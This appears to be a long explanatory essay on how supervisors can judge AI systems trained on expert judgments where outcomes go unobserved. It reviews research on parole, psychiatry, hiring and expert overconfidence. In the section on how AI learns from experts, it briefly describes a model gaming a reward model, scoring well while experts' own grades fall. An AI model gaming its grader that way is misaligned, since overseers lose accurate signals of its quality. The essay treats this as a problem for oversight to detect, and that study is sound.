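# Overseeing AI in domains where neither humans nor machines receive outcome feedback

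## Judgment without outcomes, and AI that learns from it

Outcome feedback is information about whether a judgment was right. Weather forecasters get it daily, but psychiatrists, parole boards and recruiters get far less, and for many of their decisions they get none. Psychologists have studied such experts since the 1950s, and the missing outcomes make it hard to tell how good the experts are and hard for them to improve. AI systems trained on expert judgments now raise the same problem, because people have to decide whether to rely on them, often without outcomes that would show whether the systems are right.

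A man serving fifteen years to life in New York goes before the state parole board when he reaches his minimum term. If the commissioners think he would commit another violent crime, they can deny him release. Their prediction is either right or wrong, but nothing that happens afterwards shows which, because he was not released. When the board judges him again a year or two later, it knows no more about whether its first decision was right.

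Between 2012 and 2015, 19,713 people had parole hearings in New York, and the board released about 20% of them. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) built a statistical model to predict arrests after release, but could train it only on the 4,168 men the board had released, a limitation known as the selective labels problem. Another 6,784 men whom the board had refused went free when their sentences ended, early enough for the researchers to check three years of arrest records. But those records show what the men did after more time in prison, not what they would have done if the board had granted parole. Refused applicants elsewhere can wait much longer. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) reports that in some US states, eight in ten applicants can expect a refusal and then one to fifteen years until their next hearing.

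### Four ways to lose feedback

Delay, like refusal, can deprive people of feedback. A psychotherapist can often tell within the hour whether a patient has calmed down, but will find it much harder to learn whether the patient relapses in six years, because by then the patient may have moved away or seen other therapists. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) makes this point about psychotherapists, finance professionals and intelligence analysts. They may get ample feedback on short-term tasks, but the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

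Hiring has a milder form of the parole board's problem, since employers get feedback only on the people they hire. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgment, asked how anyone could assess the performance of rejected job applicants, which is usually impossible. A recruiter who hires ten of two hundred applicants learns something about only those ten, and the best candidate may have been among the other 190.

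An expert's decision can also change the result the expert was trying to predict. Psychiatrists in Britain can use OxMIV, a tool that estimates the chance that a person with severe mental illness will offend violently within a year. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) explain that a high score can lead to more frequent follow-up visits, medication reviews and help with unstable housing. If the patient then harms nobody, you can't tell from this one case whether the risk was never high or the extra care reduced it. Large sets of clinic records have the same ambiguity, so a standard model fitted to them predicts risk under whatever treatment those clinics happened to give.

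A prediction can also help make itself come true. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and the hunches kept coming true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes both effects in modern hospitals. A model's readmission warning looks false if staff prevent the readmission, while its forecast of death looks right if doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies. In ordinary prediction, the probability of an outcome depends on the features of the case, x. When the prediction can affect the outcome, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes the probability as p\*(x, ŷ), where ŷ is the prediction, whether made by a human expert or a model.

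A model can have a good record of accuracy and still cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to cut back on radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to find the patients who will live longest, and treats only them. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who would have benefited. Those patients die sooner than before, and the model still separates longer from shorter survivors very well.

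*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation from causal inference that covers both the refused applicant and the treated patient. Y(1) is what happens to a person if the decision-maker acts, and Y(0) is what happens otherwise. Both are defined for every person, but the records contain only one. In principle, an expert can learn about the other by experiment. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter who gives better service to the customers he expects to tip well, and then finds that they do. He could test his judgment by serving some of them badly and some of the expected poor tippers attentively, at the risk of losing tips. A parole board that ran the same experiment would have to release some people it believed to be dangerous.

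Finally, people may not agree on what a good result would be. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, the New York board often refuses applicants because of their original crime, tells them to come back in a year or two, and then refuses them again for the same reason, even though the crime cannot have changed. This looks like a failure if the board's job is to predict danger, but the board may be working as intended if its job includes deciding how much punishment a murder deserves. Nobody could determine which is the case from arrest records, even complete ones.

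### Hidden truths and disputed values

Disagreement over aims differs in kind from the other three problems, which all involve questions that have an answer, even though it can't be observed. One such question is whether a man would commit a violent felony within three years of release. If one commissioner says yes and another says no, one of them is wrong. But two commissioners can agree on every fact about him, including his future, and still disagree about whether he has served long enough.

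Einhorn and Hogarth argue that a judgment is optimal only relative to an explicit, measurable criterion. When goals conflict, there is no such optimum, only trade-offs that express somebody's values. An outsider can check at most whether the decision-maker is consistent with those values.

Confusing the two kinds of question leads to unfair comparisons. An algorithm designed only to minimize risk can appear to beat a board that was pursuing both low risk and retribution. Laqueur and Copus discuss this error as "omitted payoff bias". They reply that even people who care about retribution accept risk as a legitimate consideration, so the comparison is still informative to them. That seems right, as long as readers remember that the comparison scores the board on only one of its aims.

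Values also enter through the choice of what to measure. Liu and colleagues describe tools that decide which patients get extra care by predicting their future medical costs, because billing records contain costs but no direct measure of need. Anyone can check later whether the cost predictions came true, but whether cost is an acceptable stand-in for need is a question of values. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, explicitly sets such questions aside when it plans research on human supervision. Its *Cognitive Science* assumes that an AI's outputs have a true quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it right away. Any attempt to measure an AI's accuracy without outcomes needs some version of that assumption.

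### The vocabulary of measurement, on ten invented cases

Suppose, unrealistically, that ten prisoners all go free and researchers follow each one for three years. Before release, three commissioners read the files and predict whether police will arrest each man in that time. Some months later, Commissioner A, having forgotten the first answers, rereads the files and predicts again.

| Prisoner | Arrest within three years | A | A, second reading | B | C |
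|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 to 10 | no | no | no | no | no |

The criterion is the measured result against which researchers score a judgment, in this case arrests. Arrests are an imperfect proxy for crime. Laqueur and Copus looked separately at violent felonies partly because uneven policing distorts arrest records more for offences like drug possession. The problem is worse in psychiatry, where the criterion may be another clinician's opinion. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* notes that the field relies more than the rest of medicine on subjective and indirect measurement of symptoms.

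Validity is how closely judgments track the criterion. It is usually given as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Commissioner A is right about seven of the ten men, which gives a correlation of 0.41. B and C score the same.

Reliability is how closely repeated judgments of the same case match. A's two readings agree on eight cases, a correlation of 0.60. A's answers on prisoners 3 and 4 changed between readings even though the files did not. This random variation is called noise, and it also occurs between people. A, B and C each miss a different one of the four men whom police later arrested, so a majority vote identifies all four and raises validity to 0.67.

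The vote cannot correct the board's error about prisoners 5 and 6. Suppose both committed notorious murders forty years ago and are now in their seventies, and everyone on the board overestimates the danger from such men. This is a shared bias, an error that most experts in a field make in the same direction. Neither a fourth commissioner with the same training nor a third reading would help.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often someone is right. If A claims to be 90% sure of every answer but only 70% are correct, A is overconfident. If A had claimed 70%, A would have been perfectly calibrated on these ten cases, but the predictions would have been no better. Perfectly calibrated predictions can even be useless. A commissioner who gave every prisoner a 40% chance of arrest would be perfectly calibrated if 40% of them were arrested, but the predictions wouldn't show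 which prisoners were more likely to be arrested.

In a more realistic version, the board releases people by majority vote. Only prisoners 7 to 10 go free, while prisoners 5 and 6 stay in prison. Police arrest none of the four people released, so the board's record shows no failures.

### How an AI learns from experts

Developers have three main ways of turning expert judgment into a trained system, and none of them requires the column of arrests.

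The simplest method is to copy decisions. A developer collects past files and the expert's decision on each. The model predicts each decision from the file, and training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the real decisions. Given a new file, the model outputs what the expert would probably have decided. A perfect copy of the invented board would keep prisoners 5 and 6 in prison, as the board did.

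In training on ratings, by contrast, the AI produces the answers and the experts only grade them. Training requires far more grades than experts can give, so the developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the experts' grades. The reward model then scores the AI's answers, and training reinforces whatever scores well. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes this loop with a safeguard. Training runs until the AI's answers start to score well with the reward model while the expert's own grades fall. The developer then stops, collects fresh expert feedback, updates the reward model and resumes training.

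Experts can also write down their standards. A developer can put the text into the AI's instructions, or give it to a model that grades the AI's answers during training. The AI can then apply these standards to cases no expert has looked at, though it learns only what the experts could put into words.

Real projects mix these. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Clinicians wrote ideal responses and rated the model's responses. The company's approach included detailed written guides to good and bad behaviour, and outside experts reviewed the definitions and policies behind it. In an automated test on difficult mental health conversations, the new version of GPT-5 scored 92%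 for compliance with the guides, against 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared responses found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. These changes may matter a great deal for a suicidal user, but all the figures measure conformity to a guide or to a clinician's opinion, not how the people in the conversations fared afterwards.

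Mathematics and programming are easier in this respect. Ye and Benton describe how developers in these fields train models against a verifier, such as a problem's known answer or a set of tests that a program must pass. The verifier takes few resources to run and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Ye and Benton contrast these tasks with "fuzzy" ones, which nobody can check easily and objectively.

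### The supervisor's question

A supervisor, meaning the person or body that decides whether to rely on an AI's judgments, therefore has to ask whether the AI's validity is higher or lower than the experts' for this kind of case, on an agreed criterion. The supervisor also has to ask whether, when the AI reports high confidence, it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. This second question still matters if the AI's validity is higher, because an AI can beat the experts on average and still be confidently wrong about some group of cases.

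The ten prisoners show why this is hard. One AI might side with the board's majority on every case except prisoners 5 and 6, whom it would release, while a second sides with the majority on every case except prisoners 1 and 2. Each agrees with the board on eight cases, and each might report 95% confidence on every case. Measured against the arrest column, the first AI has a validity of 1.00 and the second 0.17, but a supervisor who counts agreements without seeing that column cannot tell them apart.

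AI developers face this problem in their own work too. Ye and Benton list alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, among the fuzzy tasks, along with diplomacy and moral philosophy. In one experiment, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, using a stronger model as the grader in place of a human expert. The stronger model graded only the plans, and a plan that reads well can still lead to a worthless experiment. UK AISI expects that developers might come to rely heavily on AI for alignment research when the systems doing it may already be capable of catastrophic harm. Developers might discover a flaw in that research only after they had built the next system on it.

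## How accurate experts are when they rarely learn the outcome

To judge whether an AI is better than the experts, a supervisor first needs to know how good the experts are. Expert skill varies enormously between professions, and psychologists drew opposite conclusions about it for decades, partly because they were studying different people. Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often settled on a good plan without comparing it with any other. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitive judgments were wrong. When the two set out to write about expertise together, they expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed.

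### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein use Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition. Something in the situation calls up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were responding to by going through specific incidents with them. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

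If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only under two conditions. The environment has to contain cues that predict the outcome reliably enough to be worth learning, even if the expert can't name them. The expert also needs a chance to learn those cues, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

The first condition doesn't require certainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but better bets pay off more often, so skill can develop. Long-term political forecasting seems to fail the condition. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found after fifteen years of research that highly educated, experienced experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Firefighting in a skyscraper with unexpectedly damaged heat shielding meets the first condition but not the second. There may be signs that the building is about to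 collapse, but the firefighters have never had the chance to learn them.

Experts in psychiatry, parole and hiring lack feedback. They also have only weak cues to work with, because so much of what people do depends on things nobody can observe in advance. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives the example of the old friends a parolee happens to meet in the first few days out of jail. More feedback would not help a parole board foresee those meetings, and an AI that read the same file could not foresee them either. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) makes the general point that the predictability of a task limits how accurate any judge can be over time.

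Experts don't have to learn everything from their own cases. Medical students learn treatments from thousands of past studies before they practise on patients. Similarly, a psychiatrist who never finds out what happened to a patient can still use a warning sign that researchers tested on other patients. But somebody has to do the testing. Without it, doctors passed on a mistaken belief in bloodletting for centuries.

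### Skill at some tasks and not others

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau tried to explain why some researchers found experts impressive and others found them poor. He argued that both groups were right about the experts they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in fields like physics, where the subject matter is stable. Kahneman and Klein reproduce the lists of professions from Shanteau's review.

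| Evidence of expertise | Poor performance despite experience | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

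Psychiatrists and personnel selectors both appear in the middle column. Parole boards are on neither list, though court judges do a similar job.

Kahneman and Klein think most professions show fractionated expertise, meaning that someone is skilled at some tasks within a job and unskilled at others. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. In finance, Larrick and Feiler say an analyst can put a reasonable value on a company's stock but has almost no chance of consistently predicting how its price will change. So a supervisor learns more by asking whether psychiatrists are good at a particular judgment, such as whether a patient will relapse within a year, than by asking whether they are experts.

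Even within a single judgment, experts can do one part well and another badly. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. They rated each slide on nine features and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings had hardly any relation to how long the patients lived, but when Einhorn combined the nine feature ratings with a statistical formula, the result modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had noticed things that mattered but lost that information when they combined it in their heads.

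### Experts against formulas

Einhorn's study belongs to a line of research that the psychologist Paul Meehl made famous in 1954. Researchers give an expert and a formula information about the same cases, then compare their predictions with what happened. Meehl found about twenty such studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. Meehl had originally counted one study in the experts' favor, but a statistical error had inflated its results.

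In one of these early studies, from 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of incoming students. They had aptitude scores, school grades, personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. A formula that used only one aptitude score and the school grades predicted about as well as the counsellors for women and better than them for men.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, is the largest collection of such comparisons in this literature. It covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, containing 617 separate comparisons, and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. It counted a study as favouring either side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, Grove and Meehl's early report of the results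 listed 64 studies in which the formula was more accurate, 8 in which the experts were, and 64 rough ties. The final version moved one study from the first group to the ties. The eight studies favouring experts had nothing obvious in common, and experts with more training or experience did little or no better against the formulas.

Experts very rarely beat a formula in this literature, but almost half the studies were ties, so the common summary that "formulas beat experts" is too strong. Grove and Meehl think it fair to credit ties to the formula because it usually costs less. That is a sensible way to choose a method, but a tie doesn't show that the experts were less accurate. A formula could also win without being accurate. Kahneman and Klein note that the formulas in these studies were often wrong, only less often than the clinicians.

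They also explain why the formulas did better. People are good at finding strong, simple cues when they get enough rapid feedback, and none of the studies found clinicians missing a highly reliable cue that the formula used. When cues are weak, however, statistical analysis is better at finding them, and a formula applies them the same way every time. People's inconsistency seems to account for much of the gap. Formulas can also do better in very predictable environments, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

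### Psychiatry and clinical psychology

One of the most lopsided early results comes from psychiatry. In 1941, Wittman tested a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination, and some were highly subjective. The psychiatric staff made their own predictions at a conference before treatment began. Grove and Meehl report the results for five categories of outcome, from remission to no improvement. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The hospital's therapy staff judged each patient's outcome, and Grove and Meehl suspect that this made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

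If clinicians learned much from their cases, they should become more accurate with experience. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of the experience and accuracy of 4,607 clinicians, on judgments such as diagnosis, prognosis and choice of treatment. More experienced clinicians were more accurate, but only by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an average experienced clinician would rank at about the 55th percentile of the less experienced group. "Experience" here includes education as well as clinical work, so years of seeing patients may add even less.

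According to *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience*, recent studies have generally not found that experienced therapists' patients do better than trainees' patients. Those studies compared different therapists at one point in time, so they are weak evidence about whether any individual therapist improves.

None of this proves that missing feedback is to blame. Experience would also make little difference if the cues were too weak to learn much from, as may well be the case for suicide. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) reviewed 365 studies from fifty years of research, which contained 3,428 measurements of how well a risk factor predicted later suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and no broad category of risk factor did much better than the others. The review didn't measure the accuracy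 of psychiatrists' own forecasts, but psychiatrists who rely on these risk factors are using weak predictors. A formula might still predict better by combining many of them, and Kahneman and Klein list suicide attempts among the tasks on which formulas had their largest leads over clinicians.

The record on predicting violence is more encouraging. According to *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (2008), most people in the field thirty years earlier accepted that psychiatrists and psychologists could not predict which patients would become violent. By 2008 the field had abandoned that view, because a range of methods could predict violence consistently. Formal assessment tools may be part of the reason, so the change doesn't show how well a psychiatrist would predict violence without one.

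### Parole

The earliest known comparison of experts with a formula, by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928, covered 3,000 people released on parole from three Illinois prisons. Burgess listed 21 facts about each person, such as type of crime, age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of the cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

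Burgess used expert opinion to decide which facts were favourable and gave them all equal weight, rather than estimating their weights from the outcomes. The experts' general knowledge about parole, applied mechanically, was therefore more useful than three experts' judgments of individual prisoners. The weights in Wittman's scale were similarly set by judgment, based on earlier studies.

Dawes and colleagues describe a later study in Pennsylvania that examined more closely what parole officials could predict. John Carroll and others followed the cases of 1,035 prisoners who had parole interviews in 1977 and 1978. The parole board reached a final decision on 743 of them and released about 85%. It followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case. Interviewers also rated each prisoner's prognosis under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for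 assault.

Within a year, the board classed about a quarter of those released as failures, for reasons ranging from new crimes to technical violations of parole. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted these failures. The highest correlation between any rating and any of these outcomes was 0.06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, which is also poor, accounting for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The interviewers were somewhat better at predicting how serious a new crime would be. Among parolees convicted of new offences, their ratings of assaultive potential had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, but whether the person had ever used heroin had a correlation of 0.45.

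The figure of 0.06 probably understates the interviewers' skill a little, because of the selective labels problem. If the prisoners they recommended refusing really were the worst risks, leaving them out of the follow-up hides some of that skill. Only about 15% were refused, so the problem is much smaller than in New York, but it may partly explain the low figure.

### Hiring

Recruiters may not know which of their own methods work. In *Predicting job performance*, Dakin and Armstrong (1989) asked 21 personnel consultants, mostly from New Zealand, to rank eleven ways of choosing managers by how well they predict performance, and compared the answers with a large 1984 review of research on selection. The consultants, who said they used the methods they believed in, ranked work experience first and interviews second. In the review, these correlated with job performance at only 0.18 and 0.14.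 The best predictor in the review, at 0.53, was tests of cognitive ability, which the consultants ranked tenth. Across all eleven methods, the consultants' rankings had essentially no relation to the research.

This was a small survey, and the 1984 figures are now dated. They came mainly from entry-level jobs, although Dakin and Armstrong argue that the order is much the same for senior ones. Some interviews also do better than 0.14. Dakin and Armstrong cite studies in which structured interviews, based on a formal analysis of the job, predicted performance well.

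The more serious weakness is that most of the studies behind those correlations measured job performance by supervisors' ratings. Dakin and Armstrong cite a meta-analysis showing that such ratings correlate only weakly with actual results. A selection method could therefore score well in this research partly because it picks people whom supervisors like.

The survey also tested beliefs about methods, not how well recruiters choose people. The closest tests of that in Dawes and colleagues' review involve related decisions. In one, Robyn Dawes found that a single number, such as a student's grade-point average, predicted success in graduate school better than an admissions committee that had seen much more of the application. Formulas also predicted success in military training, and which police officers would lose their jobs, better than people did.

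### Other goals and extra information

One reasonable objection to scoring experts this way is that they may have goals other than accurate prediction. Parole boards also weigh punishment, and employers sometimes hold interviews partly for public relations. This objection is strong when researchers score decisions, but much weaker for the Pennsylvania study, where interviewers rated the risk of future crime separately from making a recommendation. Those ratings were predictions, so researchers could fairly check them against what happened.

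In most of the studies in Grove's meta-analysis, the experts also had information that the formula lacked, and in none did the formula have more information than the expert. If an expert with extra information still fails to beat the formula, a lack of information can't be the reason. But when such an expert wins, it is hard to tell whether the expert combined the facts better or just had more of them.

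Some of the exceptions in medicine look like the second case. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which an intensive care doctor who had examined the patients and taken their histories made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors' judgment at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. That suggests a formula can do at least as well as doctors once somebody records the right information. Until then, a doctor who examines the patient has an advantage, and an AI given only the file would be at the same disadvantage as the formula.

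A different objection comes from the fields Klein studied, where experts seem to perform very well although nobody records how accurate they are. Researchers often identify the best fire commanders by asking the commanders' colleagues. This is weaker evidence than a record of correct predictions, because a profession can admire people who are consistently wrong. Larrick and Feiler's example is an astrologer who reasons eloquently and consistently about the stars. An expert can also be much better than a novice but still worse than a formula, so some of the apparent disagreement between Klein's tradition and Meehl's comes from differences in what experts are compared with.

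A fire commander sees within minutes whether the fire is spreading, even if nobody writes it down. Without a dataset, outsiders can't easily measure the commander's skill, but the commander can still acquire it. A parole board that refuses an applicant can't see how that person would have behaved if released, so it can't learn from the decision in the same way. Where records are missing, a supervisor should find out whether the experts themselves ever saw the results.

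### The measured part of each field

All of the comparisons with formulas depended on outcomes that somebody had collected. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building a formula include a reliable, measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. Researchers therefore studied cases with recorded outcomes, such as prisoners whom boards had released and students whose grades were on file. They mostly couldn't study applicants who were refused or patients who moved away. Even the outcomes they had were sometimes other people's opinions, such as hospital staff's judgments of Wittman's patients and supervisors' ratings of employees.

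Experts are unlikely to be more accurate in the unmeasured part of their work, where they have even less to learn from. This is an inference from the two conditions for skilled intuition, and nobody has measured it. Formulas may also lose their advantage there, since developers can't fit them without outcome data. Burgess and Wittman built useful formulas largely from expert opinion and earlier research, so formulas might still help. But showing that theirs worked required records of what happened to 3,000 parolees and 343 patients.

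## How experts become confident without becoming accurate

Experts who rarely learn the outcome of their judgments can still be very confident in them. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth noted research showing that many expert judgments had low validity, and some had none, but the people making them were very confident. Einhorn and Hogarth argued that people gain confidence from the results they see, which can be good even when the judgment behind them is worthless.

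### A recruiter with no skill and a good record

Suppose a recruiter has 1,000 applicants for 200 jobs, and 60% of the applicants would succeed if hired. The recruiter reads every application but chooses no better than chance, so on average 120 of the 200 hires succeed. If the company then trains its new employees well and raises their success rate to 80%, the recruiter sees 160 successes and 40 failures. With the same training, 640 of the 800 rejected applicants would have succeeded too, but the recruiter never finds this out.

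Measuring the recruiter's validity requires comparing the people hired with the people rejected. The table adds a second recruiter, who has some skill but works for a company that offers no training.

| Recruiter | Successes among 200 hired | Successes there would have been among 800 rejected | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill, no training | 120 (60%) | 480 (60%) | 0 |
| No skill, good training | 160 (80%) | 640 (80%) | 0 |
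| Some skill, no training | 150 (75%) | 450 (56%) | 0.15 |

The skilled recruiter's validity is about what Dakin and Armstrong reported for interviews. But each recruiter sees only the first column of results, where the unskilled recruiter with good training has the best record.

In their 1981 review, Einhorn and Hogarth attribute such records to the base rate (here the 60% who would succeed anyway), the selection ratio (the 20% hired) and the effect of the treatment (the training). The selection ratio matters if the recruiter has at least a little skill, because the twenty most promising applicants will then succeed at a higher rate than the top five hundred. They used a formal model to show that people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

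A high base rate of success may be enough by itself to make experts confident. In the Pennsylvania parole study, the interviewers' ratings barely predicted failure, but an interviewer who followed up on every release for a year would still have seen about three successes for each failure.

Experience can make this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls, in which people remembered how many times something had happened rather than the proportion of the time it had happened. After ten years, the unskilled recruiter with good training could have made 1,600 successful hires. The success rate is still 80%, and none of it is due to the recruiter. But 1,600 successes may feel like much stronger evidence than 160.

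### Missing and misleading feedback

People who receive no feedback on a decision may take that as a sign that it was right. In *Is confidence in decisions related to feedback* (Hogarth, 2004), twenty-four executives and ten students received text messages at random moments in their daily lives. Each time, they recorded their latest decision, how confident they were that it was right, and whether they had received or expected any feedback on it. They had neither received nor expected feedback on about 40% of the decisions, but their confidence was unrelated to whether there was feedback.

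So a lack of feedback didn't seem to make people more cautious. The samples were small, though, and the decisions could be trivial. Hogarth didn't measure whether the decisions were right, so the study can't show that anyone was too confident. A separate group of 25 students who looked back over two weeks of decisions reported more feedback than the students who recorded decisions as they made them. A supervisor who asks professionals how often they learn their results may therefore get an overestimate.

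Misleading feedback can be worse than none. The physician who spread typhoid with his unwashed hands received prompt, clear and frequent feedback, and every new case seemed to confirm his hunches. Hogarth calls an environment "kind" if the feedback people receive there is accurate and "wicked" if it isn't. The physician's ward was wicked. The recruiter's company is too, though less dramatically, because when good training helps new employees succeed, their success looks like the result of good hiring.

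### Evidence that fits together

People can also become confident before any outcome arrives. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were not. Participants were more confident when they used the correlated pair, whose scores tended to be similar. They should have been less confident, because a second test that measures nearly the same thing as the first adds little information.

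When two tests predict grades equally well, the second adds less information the more it correlates with the first. If each test correlates r with grades and s with the other test, their best weighted combination correlates √(2r² / (1 + s)) with grades. When r is 0.4, two uncorrelated tests together reach 0.57, but two tests that correlate at 0.8 reach only 0.42, hardly better than either test alone.

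Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "illusion of validity" for this tendency to feel very confident in highly fallible judgments. A psychiatric file could easily produce it. If three clinicians' notes agree because each read the previous note, the file will seem more convincing than three separate assessments that partly conflict.

Experts can know that their predictions are weak and still make them too confidently. Kahneman and Tversky describe the experienced officers who selected candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The officers knew of research showing that their predictions had a validity of only about 0.20 to 0.40. At a validity of 0.3, the most accurate predictions would vary only 30% as much as the actual grades, so most candidates should get a prediction close to the average. But across more than 200 cases, the officers predicted the top two grades exactly as often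 as candidates later earned them.

In another experiment, people read short personality sketches and guessed which of nine subjects the person described was studying. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that students like them were right about 27% of the time, and told a second group to expect 55% accuracy. On average, the first group put the chance that their first choice was right at 56%, and the second group put it at 70%. Hearing the lower figure made people less confident, but their confidence was still about twice what that figure justified.

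### More case material

Professionals often want more information before they commit to a judgment. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested how extra information affects judgment. Eight clinical psychologists and 24 students read the life story of a man called Joseph Kidd in four parts. After each part they answered the same multiple-choice questions about him and said how likely each answer was to be right.

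After reading the first part of the case, the psychologists and students answered 26% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 20%, and their average confidence was 33%. As they read on, they became steadily more confident but not significantly more accurate. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the students', but a study with eight psychologists and one case could have missed a modest professional advantage. The evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger because everyone answered the same questions each time.

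Interviews are an especially vivid source of extra information. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students predict other students' grades from background information such as past grades and, in some cases, an interview as well. Their predictions were less accurate for the students they had interviewed. The interviewers also didn't notice that some interviewees were answering questions at random, and felt they had got to know them about as well as those who answered honestly.

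Those interviewers were amateurs, but professionals show some of the same weakness. Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016), in *Overconfidence in Personnel Selection*, asked people responsible for hiring to predict candidates' job performance. Those who saw test scores and information from an unstructured interview were more overconfident than those who saw only the scores. Neither study shows that all interviews are harmful, and structured interviews did much better in the research that Dakin and Armstrong cite, perhaps because they make it harder for the interviewer to form an impression from irrelevant answers.

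### Patterns that are not there

Experts may also believe they have learned something from their cases when they haven't. In the 1960s, many clinical psychologists asked patients to draw a person and looked for signs of mental problems in the drawing. They believed, for example, that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, although research had failed to confirm such signs. In *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations* (1967), Loren and Jean Chapman showed students drawings, each with a description of the supposed patient's symptoms. They had paired the drawings and symptoms so that the two were unrelated, but the students still "discovered" many of the same signs that the clinicians used.

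In 1969 the Chapmans found a similar effect with the Rorschach inkblot test, which clinicians then used to identify homosexuality in men. Clinicians favoured plausible-seeming signs that research had found invalid, and largely overlooked less obvious signs that research supported. Students who studied invented records made the same mistake, even when the less obvious signs did correlate with homosexuality in those records. The students had no clinical training to mislead them, so clinicians could also reach the same false belief separately, from ordinary associations such as the one between suspicion and eyes, and then take their colleagues' agreement as confirmation.

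Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes (Nickerson, 1998). Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that a similar bias produces overconfidence within a single judgment, because once people lean towards an answer, they may search their memory mainly for reasons to support it.

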